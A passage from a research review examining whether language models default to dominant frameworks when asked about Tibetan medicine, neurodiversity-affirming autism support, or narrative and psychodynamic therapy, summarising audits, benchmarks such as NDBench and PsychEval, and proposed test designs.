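For written answers, researchers could also supply the first piece of the correct answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a model the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of its errors on longer answers in English. The gains were smaller in Russian and Arabic, where the first token often covers little of the answer, so a Tibetan version might need to supply a whole syllable. Because the hint gives away part of the answer, researchers would also need to test equally plausible wrong beginnings.

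The next step is to ask the clinical question with and without an instruction to answer according to Tibetan medicine. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. It had the local knowledge but didn't use it by default. Including a single culturally specific word, such as the name of a local dish, closed much of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. The Tibetan terms in TreeProbe's questions may already have this effect, in which case an explicit instruction would add little.

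Naming the context doesn't always stop a model from giving the dominant answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in their questions, American answers made up a larger share of the errors in more accurate models than in less accurate ones. They conclude that the bias is more than random guessing when a model lacks knowledge. This is plausible, but they didn't check whether the models knew the local answers to the questions they got wrong.

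Combining these steps would give a different pattern for each explanation:

| Completes the source passage | Correct when told to use Tibetan medicine | Correct without being told | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The model lacks the knowledge |
| Yes | No | No | It has stored the text but can't recall or apply it |
| Yes | Yes | No | It uses another system by default |

The questions should have equal numbers of Tibetan and outside wrong options, so that evenly spread errors would give a drift score of zero. Much of the material already exists, because Zhang and colleagues have linked their records of 467 diseases to passages in the *Four Tantras*. Running the same procedure with Chinese medicine as the requested system would be a useful comparison, since some models have learned much more about it. If those models completed the Chinese passages correctly but still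 gave biomedical answers when told to use Chinese medicine, a shortage of text would be an unlikely explanation.

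## Whether the model takes the words without the practice: autism support

A model may do badly at Tibetan medicine because its training data contains little about it. Neurodiversity-affirming autism support is less affected, because people write about it in ordinary English and its terms are now widespread. But *Listening with Humility* notes that some people use "neurodiversity affirming care" as a marketing tactic. A model will therefore have learned the vocabulary partly from people who don't practise the approach, which makes fallback a real risk.

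To show that this happens, researchers would have to ask a model for affirming support and then examine both what it recommends and how it describes autism. Most studies so far have done only one of these things, or neither.

### The deficit model and affirming practice

The deficit model treats autism as a set of impairments to be corrected. Standard diagnostic tools reflect this model. *The Experiences of Clinicians Conducting Neurodiversity-Affirmative Formal Autism Identification (Assessment) for Children* (Crosskey, 2026) describes them as focusing on what an autistic person cannot do compared with a non-autistic one. Early behavioural intervention reflected the model too. The psychologist Ivar Lovaas wrote that some children had recovered from autism and were "indistinguishable from their normal friends". *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention* quotes this phrase and points out that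 most autistic people do not hope for "normalcy". Even some who had good experiences of behavioural intervention thought it could focus too much on making children look normal.

Neurodiversity-affirming practice, by contrast, changes surroundings and expectations instead of training people to appear non-autistic. Autistic people still get help. According to *Mindshift in autism*, clinicians who work this way let the client's wishes set the targets, treat co-occurring conditions and not autism itself, and aim to improve quality of life. *Priorities and Perspectives Regarding Goals and Outcomes of Support for Autistic Children*, a systematic review, lists five core principles:

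- build on the person's strengths
- support self-determination
- adapt environments and teach the people around the person
- value different ways of communicating
- recognise differences in how people sense and process things

*An integrative approach between neurodiversity perspectives and quality of life models* notes that the field still lacks a clear operational definition of affirming practice. Human practice is also mixed, since some of the studies in the systematic review adapted children's environments but kept traditional behaviour-focused elements. Fallback is therefore harder to identify here than in narrative therapy, where published guides set out which questions to ask. Still, a plan that rewards a child for hiding a harmless habit is clearly not affirming, even if its wording is warm.

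### Masking and the double empathy problem

Masking means hiding autistic traits. A glossary in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) gives the example of suppressing stimming (repetitive movement such as hand-flapping) to appear non-autistic. *Chasing Shadows* (2026) describes masking as a response to social pressure that people can rarely refuse and that often becomes a habit. Research has linked masking to worse mental and physical wellbeing.

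An adviser who suggests masking may mean well. An autistic employee may have good reason to fear what colleagues will think, and might decide that masking is safer than risking their job. An affirming practitioner would respect that decision but would not start by assuming that the employee should look more normal.

The deficit model also attributes misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to the autistic person's poor social skills. Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, argued instead that the difficulty is mutual, and called this the double empathy problem. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which non-autistic people struggled to recognise autistic people's facial expressions and understand their mental states. If Milton is right, a course that teaches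 only autistic people to read others does not address the difficulty non-autistic people have in reading them.

### Why vocabulary is a poor guide to advice

Suppose a parent asks how to help a boy who covers his ears and runs out of the school lunch hall. The table gives four invented answers.

| | Trains the boy to stay | Changes where he eats |
|---|---|---|
| Medical words | "Children with ASD have sensory deficits. Reward him for each extra minute he tolerates." | "Children with ASD have sensory deficits. Let him eat in a quieter room." |
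| Affirming words | "His sensory differences are valid. Celebrate each extra minute he stays with a sticker." | "His sensory differences are valid. Ask him where he would like to eat." |

A check of vocabulary alone can tell the top row from the bottom row, but the column determines what happens to the boy at lunch. If the parent had asked for affirming support, the bottom-left answer would be fallback. The top-right answer would do badly in a vocabulary check, even though it gets the boy a quiet place to eat.

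### Two audits of vocabulary

For *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use*, Rakap, Gulboy and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot 44 questions that parents often ask. They did this in May 2025, in English from the United States, England and Türkiye, and in Turkish from Türkiye. Four researchers rated each answer's language as mainly medical, mixed or mainly neurodiversity-affirming. The table shows the share of answers rated mainly medical.

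| Country and language | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 61% | 71% | 68% |
| England, English | 57% | 68% | 71% |
| Türkiye, English | 64% | 66% | 68% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 71% | 66% | 77% |

No English group had more than one mainly affirming answer out of 44 (about 2%). There were three out of 396 across all the English groups and four out of 132 in Turkish.

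The questions may be part of the reason, since 15 of the 44 were about diagnosis, risk factors and causes, which invite medical terms. The answers were also accurate by the researchers' standards, with average scores in English between 3.63 and 3.97 out of 4, so a developer who tested only for accuracy would have found little to fix.

*LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers* (Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek with 24 questions in English, asked on behalf of parents in Saudi Arabia. The models averaged 2.12, 2.14 and 2.21 on a scale from 1 (mainly deficit-based) to 3 (mainly affirming), so all three used a mixed register, with no significant difference between them.

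Every question began by introducing the parents of a child "possibly suffering from autism". The researchers' own scale gives "suffering from autism" as an example of deficit-based language. Akhund and colleagues admit that this wording may have pushed the models towards medical terms.

On the same numerical scale, the English answers in the first audit would average about 1.35. The audits defined the lowest rating differently, so this doesn't show that the models in the second audit were more affirming. The first audit gave that rating to answers in mainly medical language, while the second gave it only to answers with words such as "cure" and "abnormal". An answer full of neutral clinical terms could easily have scored 1 in the first audit and 2 in the second.

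Neither audit asked for affirming support, so the audits can't reveal fallback, and Mollema's questions about Akan concepts can't either. The audits also don't show whether a medically worded answer would advise changing the child or the lunch hall.

A developer can also describe a product as sensitive to neurodiversity without anyone testing whether its advice is affirming. In *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, Brown, Muscat and colleagues (2026) evaluated Hazel, a chatbot for parents that its developer fine-tuned "with a focus on neurodiversity". They rated its answers to 400 parents' questions on ten criteria, including crisis response, tone, usefulness and consistency with the evidence. Hazel averaged more than 4.5 out of 5 on each.

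None of the ten criteria measures whether the advice is affirming. The evaluators, who also wrote the paper, had backgrounds in clinical psychology and behaviour analysis. Advice to reward the boy for staying in the lunch hall could have scored as highly as advice to find him a quieter room. Hazel may well give affirming advice, but these scores are not evidence that it does.

### Inclusive language about characters who need fixing

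In *As an Autistic Person Myself*, Park, Min and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions about autistic people in GPT-3.5's responses. They asked the model to invent three characters in a virtual town, choose one to be autistic, explain the choice and revise the character if necessary. They repeated this 800 times and analysed 200 of the responses in detail.

GPT-3.5's responses were full of inclusive language. They praised diversity and representation, and sometimes described the model itself as autistic. But they also treated autism as something to overcome. One character was determined to "not let his autism hold him back". Another "could still thrive" with proper support, where "still" suggests that thriving would otherwise be unlikely.

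In one response, an autistic character goes to a networking event with a friend or mentor for support. Park and colleagues observe that GPT-3.5 frequently supplied such an ally and did not suggest that the organisers make the event more comfortable. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing affirming words combined with deficit reasoning, since the character gets help with an event that stays the same.

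Park and colleagues call the combination a "bias paradox". They borrow the term from feminist philosophy, where it describes a problem for people who think all knowledge depends on social position. Those people have to explain why anyone should trust one position, including their own, over another. Park and colleagues suggest a model has a similar conflict between the deficit views in its training text and its developers' efforts to make it inclusive.

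That explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not compare GPT-3.5 before and after post-training. The study also reports the conflict between inclusive language and deficit reasoning as a theme, without counting how many responses contained both. It did not ask the model to think as an affirming practitioner would, and asking it to pick which of three strangers is autistic is likely to elicit stereotypes.

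GPT-3.5 often chose software engineers, and 72% of the characters it chose were male. Park and colleagues compare this with a recent estimate of three autistic males for every autistic female. However, in half of the trials all three characters had the same gender, so the model could not choose between genders. In the remaining trials it chose 376 men and 24 women, or about sixteen men for every woman, so the 72% figure greatly understates the stereotype.

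### Simulated students and one-sided accommodation

Park and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, play four college students who had to finish a group assignment by five o'clock. One student was autistic, and the others knew this. The researchers ran the simulation 120 times, giving each student the autistic role in a quarter of the runs. After each conversation, they questioned the two characters who had taken part, and GPT-4o-mini answered as each of them.

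Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of their conversations with an autistic partner, compared with 43% of those with another non-autistic partner. The researchers also asked both partners whether the other's being autistic or non-autistic had an effect. The table shows how often the characters answered yes.

| Question | Non-autistic character, about an autistic partner | Autistic character, about a non-autistic partner |
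|---|---|---|
| Did you treat your partner differently because of this? | 77.0% | 38.6% |
| Did you have difficulties because of this? | 34.9% | 75.5% |

GPT-4o-mini portrayed the autistic students as the ones who struggle and the other students as the ones who adapt. It also had the autistic students rate their treatment at 9.2 out of 10, and often had them express gratitude for it. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents autistic people as socially dependent.

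The percentages alone are weak evidence for this. Affirming practitioners also ask other people to adapt, so a classmate who speaks clearly to an autistic student may be doing what these practitioners would recommend. The double empathy problem also predicts difficulties on both sides.

The explanations are better evidence. GPT-4o-mini described the autistic students as overwhelmed, slow to express ideas and likely to miss social cues, and it raised no such concerns about the others. In one explanation, it wrote that an autistic student's attention to detail might slow the group down. If the model had followed Milton's account, it would also have described non-autistic students who were vague or misread their partner, and both students would have had something to learn.

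This is deficit reasoning in supportive language, as in the earlier study. But the researchers drew attention to autism in their questions and never asked GPT-4o-mini to follow the double empathy account. They propose building that account into future models. A simple next step would be to describe it to the model, rerun the simulation and see whether the explanations become less one-sided.

### How advice changes when a user mentions autism

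Stories about invented students may not predict what a model tells a real person. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied requests for advice. They wrote a dilemma for each of twelve stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance. One dilemma was whether to go out for drinks with colleagues or go home and rest. Six models wrote 120 variations of each dilemma.

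The same six models chose between the two options under four conditions:

1. The user says nothing about themselves.
2. The user says that they are autistic.
3. The user claims the stereotypical trait, for example by saying that they are introverted.
4. The user claims the opposite trait.

This produced about 345,000 responses. Conditions 3 and 4 are a useful addition, because they show whether a dilemma is sensitive to the stereotype at all. To measure the effect of disclosing autism, the researchers calculated

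gap = |P_autistic − P_none| / max(P_autistic, P_none),

where each P is the share of responses that recommend a given option. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation 15.5% of the time when the user said nothing about autism and 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed it. The gap is (74.4 − 15.5)/74.4, or 0.79. A rise from 5% to 10% would also give a gap of 0.5, so the measure can make a small change look large. Claude's change was large by any measure.

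On average, disclosure made the six models about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation. Most of them also became more likely to recommend sticking with something familiar, avoiding a confrontation or staying home from a date. Disclosure changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

The researchers then checked whether "I am autistic" had the same effect as claiming the stereotypical trait. If a model treats the two statements alike, both should have large effects in the same dilemmas. For Claude, the correlation between the effects of claiming autism and claiming introversion was 0.55. Averaged over all twelve stereotypes, the correlation ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek, so these stereotypes explain only part of the change. A low correlation doesn't rule them out, because a model that became more cautious by the same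 amount in every dilemma would also produce one.

It is hard to say whether the cautious advice reflects the deficit model. Someone could say "Stay home and rest" out of respect for a tired person's needs, or because they assume an autistic person can't cope with a party. A model also had to choose between sending the user into the situation and keeping them out of it, so it couldn't offer what an affirming practitioner might well suggest, such as a quieter bar or going for half an hour.

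Wohn, who is autistic, interviewed eleven autistic adults about the results, and they disagreed. One thought the advice for autistic users read like "neurotypical advice for autistics". Another said of its caution, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." A third was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while a fourth thought the same answer made sense. A participant who worried about burnout was glad of the caution. Some found the changes helpful in one situation and patronising in another, and most would still tell a model that they are autistic.

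One participant had assumed a model's reasoning was condescending, then read its explanation and found the reasoning was about the user's comfort. An explanation can therefore change how people judge a recommendation. But a model can also write a considerate explanation for advice it would give any autistic user, and that user would have no way of knowing the advice was generic.

"Neurotypical advice for autistics" would describe fallback well if the users had asked for a different kind of advice, but they had only disclosed that they were autistic. The study is strong evidence that these six models, all now old, generalised about autistic people. It does not show how they would have responded to a request for affirming advice.

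### NDBench and the instruction not to recommend masking

Some people ask a model to help them mask. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of social media posts, describes autistic users who rely on ChatGPT to get by in non-autistic surroundings. It warns that this could become "automated masking", in which the model removes the user's own voice from their writing.

Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested how models respond to such requests in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*. Their benchmark, NDBench, has 24 questions in four categories: planning tasks, technical explanations, emotional distress and requests for help acting more normal. They put these questions to a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three conditions. The first had no system prompt, which is the text that sets up a model before the user's question. The second had a system prompt describing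 the user's condition, traits and preferences, and the third added instructions on how to adapt.

The researchers wrote four user profiles, covering autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD. They tested two models on 24 questions for each profile under three conditions, which produced 576 outputs. Only 96 of these were written for the autism-only profile, so NDBench is not mainly a test of autism support.

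Two language models scored how far each output encouraged masking, from 0 to 4. The table gives the averages.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 chat model |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Profile only | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Profile and instructions | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Giving the models a profile of the user barely changed their advice to mask, but it did change the form of their answers. The answers had more headings and over 75% fewer hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". The models may adapt only their presentation to a user, or they may simply have followed the profile, which included preferences for format and tone but no request for affirming support.

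The added instructions reduced the masking scores by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT. Elsewhere in the paper, Gupta and Buryi give slightly lower final scores of 0.29 and 0.40, but the pattern is the same.

However, the instructions told the models not to advise users to "seem normal", "act neurotypical" or "mask", and to acknowledge the pressure on the user and offer other strategies instead. The judges were looking for the same advice that the instructions prohibited, so the scores measure how well the models followed a rule. A model could do that without understanding why masking is harmful. The result is still useful to developers, who can reduce advice to mask by forbidding it.

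Even as a test of obedience, the result is less impressive than it looks. The averages cover all 24 questions, but only one of the four categories asked for help with acting normal. If the categories were equal in size and the other three produced no masking advice, GPT's average in that category would have been about 3.1 out of 4 without a system prompt and 2.0 with the instructions. These are the highest possible averages, and the true ones are probably lower, but the ban clearly did not eliminate the advice.

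In one question, an employee whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" in meetings asks, "How do I force myself to act more normal?" Without a system prompt, both models gave tips on behaving like a neurotypical person in a meeting. With the instructions, both rejected the idea that the employee should act normal. One proposed working out what the boss means and building "a practical system you can use". The other offered "a translation system" for turning vague social cues into concrete ones.

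These are better answers, since understanding a cue is different from hiding a trait, and the employee asked for help with meetings. But both quoted passages leave the interpreting to the employee. On Milton's account the boss is also failing to communicate, so an affirming practitioner would probably suggest asking the boss to explain "read the room". One of the models called part of the situation "a them problem, not a you problem", which is close to Milton's idea. But the masking score does not measure whether the rest of its advice gave the boss anything to do, which is what matters here.

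### A request that would reveal fallback

NDBench could test for fallback if researchers added a condition in which they ask the model to answer as a neurodiversity-affirming practitioner, without listing any rules. This is the simplest form of steerable pluralism, and it resembles what a parent or teacher might type. If the answers became warmer but still recommended masking, the model would have adopted the approach's language without its practice. If the advice improved only when the researchers added explicit rules, that would suggest the model can produce affirming advice but does not connect it with the approach's name.

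The questions should include cases that the rules don't mention. A teacher might ask for help writing a sticker chart for "quiet hands", which in practice means no hand-flapping. A model that had only learned to avoid recommending masking might write the chart, because the request doesn't mention masking. A model that understood the approach would ask what the flapping does for the child and whether it causes any harm.

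Scorers could then ignore the vocabulary and record who has to change under the plan, who chose the goal and what counts as success. If the plan gives the boy in the lunch hall a sticker for every extra minute he stays, he has to change, an adult chose the goal and endurance counts as success. If it gives him a quieter room that he picked himself, all three answers are different.

Some cases should involve an autistic person who wants to learn a conventional social skill, such as making small talk before a job interview. Self-determination is one of the five principles, so an affirming practitioner would help, perhaps after asking whether the employer could also change the interview. A model would impose a goal on the user if it refused to help and explained the harms of masking, or if it recommended masking unasked.

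## Whether a model can practise a therapy other than the dominant one

Researchers could test whether a model falls back on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) by telling it to work as a narrative or psychodynamic therapist and counting how often it uses CBT techniques instead. So far they have mostly built systems and tests for CBT.

### How much of the work is on CBT

*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) summarises 14 reviews of mental health chatbots, twelve of which report the therapies used. CBT appears in all twelve and accounts for most of the studies in seven. By their combined figures, 96 of 162 studies (59%) used CBT, alone or with something else. This is a rough count because some studies appear in several reviews. Many of the chatbots were also older programs that followed fixed rules. None of the twelve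 reviews lists narrative or psychodynamic therapy by name.

The imbalance is larger in the dialogues that developers use to train models. CACTUS, a set of synthetic CBT conversations, has 31,577 dialogues. *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares CACTUS with three earlier datasets that it classifies as covering more than one school, which total 6,466 dialogues. *EFT-CoT* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) names seven systems built on CBT before presenting its own, which is based on emotion-focused therapy.

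However, much of the research follows no school of therapy. Na, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy*, reviewed 69 studies and found that only 32.8% used any psychotherapy theory. The studies that used one concentrated on CBT, and humanistic therapy was especially rare. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that six of 20 studies of therapeutic chatbots explicitly adopted a psychological theory. Pan and colleagues list no school for the largest dataset in their comparison, which has 55,165 dialogues. CBT therefore dominates among the named therapies, but a model may have learned even more from supportive conversations that follow no particular therapy.

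### Why developers choose CBT

CBT divides into steps that fit a short written exchange. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes its central technique as helping the client identify an automatic thought, questioning it, and then helping the client construct a more balanced one. One system that Du and colleagues list completes a version of this in three turns. A psychodynamic therapist may need months to notice that a patient treats her the way he treated his father, and this is much harder to turn into a training example.

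CBT also has the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to score a therapist's sessions. Developers can have a language model use the scale to score thousands of dialogues. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers use the scores as rewards in training.

But other schools of therapy have scales too. *Measuring Verbal Psychotherapeutic Techniques*, an older review, found 18 measures of therapists' technique that were tied to a particular approach or setting. Twelve were psychodynamic and only three were cognitive behavioural, so a lack of scales can't explain why developers neglect psychodynamic therapy. CBT's convenient short steps and its large lead in the number of trials probably matter more.

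People who build alternatives to CBT may still borrow from it. Du and colleagues wanted a model that would stay with a person's feelings and bodily sensations instead of correcting their thoughts. Yet one of their system's eight components extracts the user's "core beliefs", which Pan and colleagues give as an example of something specific to CBT. Emotion-focused therapists may well discuss beliefs, so this isn't clearly a mistake, but one of them should check this design choice.

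### PsychEval's scores for five schools

Pan and colleagues made the broadest attempt to cover other schools. They collected 369 case reports from psychology journals and used GPT-5 to turn each one into a course of therapy, usually six to ten sessions long. For each session, GPT-5 selected techniques from lists based on the school's textbooks and practical guides. A language model then scored the dialogues on scales meant for the relevant school.

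| School | Cases | Fidelity scale | PsychEval | Best earlier dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 148 | Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale | 9.19 | 4.47 |
| Psychodynamic | 50 | Psychodynamic Supervision Checklist | 7.27 | 4.26 |
| Humanistic (50) and behavioural (43) | 93 | Therapist Empathy Scale | 7.36 | 5.71 |
| | | Therapeutic Focus Scale | 3.14 | 1.85 |
| Postmodern | 50 | Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity scale | 5.88 | 2.94 |
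| Integrative | 28 | None reported | | |

CBT has the highest score, but the scales measure different things, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 is better at CBT than at psychodynamic therapy. GPT-5 also wrote both sides of the scored dialogues, with a published case report to guide it. A model talking to a real client has no such report and doesn't control what the client says.

I would also want practitioners to check the scoring, because CACTUS was built specifically for CBT but scored 1.41 on the CBT scale. Either CACTUS contains very poor CBT or the scoring model measured something other than CBT.

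The choice of scale is a bigger problem for narrative therapy. It usually counts as postmodern, and the scale for postmodern therapies comes from motivational interviewing, in which the therapist draws out a client's own reasons for changing. A good narrative conversation could score badly on it. Pan and colleagues also use one template for every school, and its session plans include a field for psychoeducation (what the therapist will teach the client). This suits CBT much better than narrative therapy, where the therapist tries not to act as the expert on the client's life.

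The PsychEval dialogues are public, so researchers could still use them to test directly whether GPT-5 falls back on CBT. Pan and colleagues report a CBT score only for the CBT dialogues, but others could score the psychodynamic and postmodern dialogues for specific CBT techniques, such as questioning the evidence for a belief. If these techniques appeared often, GPT-5 would have fallen back on CBT even when given another school's techniques.

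### Four therapists and 240 simulated patients

*All Therapies Are Equal* (Liu, 2025) is an MIT thesis on which school of therapy suits a chatbot best. Liu had GPT-4.1-mini act as a CBT, narrative, psychodynamic or solution-focused therapist.

Each therapist model had two versions, one of which first reflected on what the patient might be thinking. In total, the therapists held 240 sessions with scripted patients that were also language models.

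Solution-focused therapy improved the patients' projected scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, by around four points, significantly more than the other three schools. Immediate distress fell modestly and by similar amounts in all four, and the extra reflection made no difference. Liu concludes that models are currently good at brief, rule-based therapies.

The PHQ-9 measures how often someone has had nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. A simulated patient doesn't live through two weeks before or after therapy, so the score is a model's guess about how such a person would answer. Solution-focused therapists ask clients to describe a better future and times when the problem was absent. Their questions fill the transcript with hopeful statements, and a model that continues it may well predict a lower score, whether or not a depressed person would feel better.

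The simulated patients responded differently under one of the instructions, which suggests that GPT-4.1-mini didn't conduct the same session under all of them. But the result can't show whether the narrative sessions contained narrative therapy, because a narrative therapist who kept asking for evidence might have produced the same score.

### Real people and a simulated narrative therapist

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Reframe Your Life Story*. They gave seven models the same detailed instructions to act as narrative therapists. They also used GPT-4o to build a more elaborate system that chose a stage of narrative therapy for each reply, decided how deeply to explore it, and looked up five examples of experts' responses.

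Two hundred people, mostly college students, each talked to one system about a personal problem for at least half an hour without knowing which one. They then rated it from 1 to 5 on reassurance and on three processes central to narrative therapy. The table shows how GPT-4o's ratings changed as Feng and colleagues added each component.

| GPT-4o with | Reassurance | Externalizing the problem | Finding another story | Reconnecting with important people |
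|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 3.11 | 2.75 | 2.52 | 2.49 |
| Choice of stage | 3.16 | 2.83 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Choice of stage and depth | 3.13 | 2.92 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Stage, depth and expert examples | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.42 | 3.37 |

All seven models did better at reassurance than at helping people find another story about themselves. The expert examples accounted for 0.68 of the 0.90-point gain on the second skill. This fits the view that models lack good examples of the practice, and suggests that a fairly small collection can help. With only 20 people per system, the exact figures are uncertain.

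The study also shows that simulated clients can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 3.57 when GPT-4o played the clients and did the scoring, but 2.59 with real people. Feng and colleagues think simulated clients are too compliant.

But the study doesn't show what the models did in place of narrative therapy. The participants weren't narrative therapists, and most wouldn't have been able to recognise a CBT question. Two researchers with backgrounds in narrative therapy examined some of the transcripts, but they coded signs of change in what the clients said, not the techniques the models used.

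### Asking questions and giving advice

A model that fails at narrative therapy may be comforting people and telling them what to do rather than practising CBT.

For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) had 17 licensed therapists reply to scripted messages from two fictional clients. One client was caught between his girlfriend and his parents, and the other was depressed and became suicidal. The researchers sent the same messages to chatbots in May 2024, then coded what each reply did. The table gives the average totals.

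| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the client to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught the client something | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the client said or did | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 392.5 | 1,414.9 |

The chatbots wrote more than three times as much as the therapists, so comparing total suggestions can mislead. Per thousand words, the therapists made about eight suggestions and the chatbots about five. The difference in questions was much larger, with the therapists asking about 17 per thousand words and the chatbots two.

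The therapists liked the chatbots' empathy but thought they gave advice before learning enough to make it useful. One called a suggestion to do relaxing activities "just so generic." When the second client became suicidal and needed firm direction, the chatbots became less directive.

Nobody had asked these chatbots to practise a particular therapy, so their responses show what models of that period did by default, not whether they fall back on the dominant therapy when asked for another. A good cognitive therapist would object to these responses as much as a narrative therapist would, because Beck's method depends on asking questions, and a therapist who hands over a list of coping tips has skipped them.

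Other evidence is consistent with this. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* examined two chatbots with CBT in their names and found no CBT principles in their conversations. The evaluators couldn't identify a therapeutic approach in the other chatbots either. Vega-Barbas and colleagues' models rarely named CBT as their framework, which is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to use it, although naming a framework is different from practising it.

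Users may not notice that anything is missing. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 people read responses to couple therapy scenarios and generally rated ChatGPT's higher than therapists' on key principles of therapy. Different schools share these principles, so a warm, sensible reply could score well without following any particular school.

### What would distinguish CBT from generic advice

There is no known study in which researchers told a model to act as a psychodynamic, person-centred or narrative therapist and then counted the CBT techniques it used. Practitioners of those schools also do not seem to have blindly rated a model's attempt at their therapy. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) used blinded clinicians, but for internet-based CBT. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer-4 (GPT-4) generated psychological reports in psychodynamic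 perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) studied written reports about clients, and a model could write a good report without being able to conduct a session. The claim that models use CBT when told to practise another therapy is therefore untested in psychotherapy. The answer about Failure used throughout is an invented example.

The most useful comparison would be between a model told to do narrative therapy and the same model told to do CBT:

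| Instruction | If the model slips into CBT | If it slips into generic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Practise narrative therapy | It questions the evidence for the client's beliefs and proposes ways to test them | It reassures the client and offers tips |
| Practise CBT | It does the same, correctly | It still reassures the client and offers tips |

The second row is decisive because only the generic-advice explanation predicts that the model will fail at CBT too. The evidence is mixed. The two chatbots with CBT in their names failed, but Scholich and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots kept to CBT more closely than human peer counsellors did. Both explanations could be partly right. A model might practise CBT when asked for it, give generic advice when no therapy is specified, and mix the two when asked for narrative therapy.

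Researchers would have to decide carefully what counts as CBT, because a count of CBT vocabulary would not distinguish advice from therapy. "Try challenging your negative thoughts" comes from CBT but has become a standard self-help tip, so a model that says it has given advice, whereas one that asks what the client's boss actually said, and what else it might have meant, has started to do cognitive therapy.

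Suitable tools already exist. The list that Scholich and colleagues used to code replies describes 60 things therapists do, grouped under eight headings that include cognitive, psychodynamic and person-centred therapy. *Move by Move* (2026) presents a shorter version for measuring how models conduct psychotherapy. Narrative therapy isn't one of the eight headings, so researchers could use the list to detect CBT in a narrative session, but narrative therapists would have to judge whether the rest was good narrative therapy.

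Another option is to have language models score transcripts on a 60-item CBT scale, as Pillai and colleagues did. They tested the method on 102 sessions from a trial in which one therapist delivered both CBT and supportive contact, and the scores reliably separated the two. However, supportive contact is easy to distinguish from CBT, and a narrative therapy session might be harder. The scale also gives credit when a therapist was right to leave a technique out, so a check for unwanted CBT would need to count only the techniques that appear.

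Human narrative therapists should reply to the same clients as the model for comparison, because they sometimes ask about evidence too. If the model asks about evidence no more often than they do, its occasional CBT question shouldn't count as falling back on CBT. If the model mainly gives tips whichever therapy it is told to practise, adding narrative therapy transcripts to its training data would solve only part of the problem, and developers should first train it to ask more questions and wait for the answers.

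## Who can judge whether a representation is faithful

To tell whether a model has fallen back on the dominant approach, someone has to look at its answer and see that the reasoning is wrong. Studies have relied on different people, or on software, to do this. Tibetan physicians helped write and check TreeProbe's questions. Autistic adults commented on the advice models gave to autistic users. Psychologists and behaviour analysts rated Hazel, the chatbot for parents. Two language models scored NDBench.

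None of the four kinds of judge considered here is ideal. Practitioners know the approach but have a stake in it. Community members know what it is like to receive support but may not know the method. Outside experts have less to gain but often share the dominant perspective. An LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, is cheap to run but may make the mistakes it is supposed to detect.

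### What a claim of erasure has to specify

Liu and colleagues break a claim of erasure into six components. Their example is a news summary that ends, "He then died in an officer-involved shooting." This wording plays down the officers' role, as news reports often have. A better version would say that police officers shot and killed him.

The same components can describe a summary of treatment options. Suppose a health service's leaflet for parents of autistic children describes four kinds of support, and a model's summary mentions only three.

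| Component | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what someone has erased | Neurodiversity-affirming support |
| Object of analysis | Where the erasure appears | The model's summary |
| Base knowledge | The information the output should reflect | The leaflet |
| Background conditions | Patterns that it would be wrong to reproduce | A history of training autistic children to look non-autistic, with little say for autistic people |
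| Alternative | An output that does less to reproduce those patterns | A summary of the same length that includes all four options and says that the affirming one is largely untested |
| De-emphasis | How the output falls short of the alternative | One option is missing |

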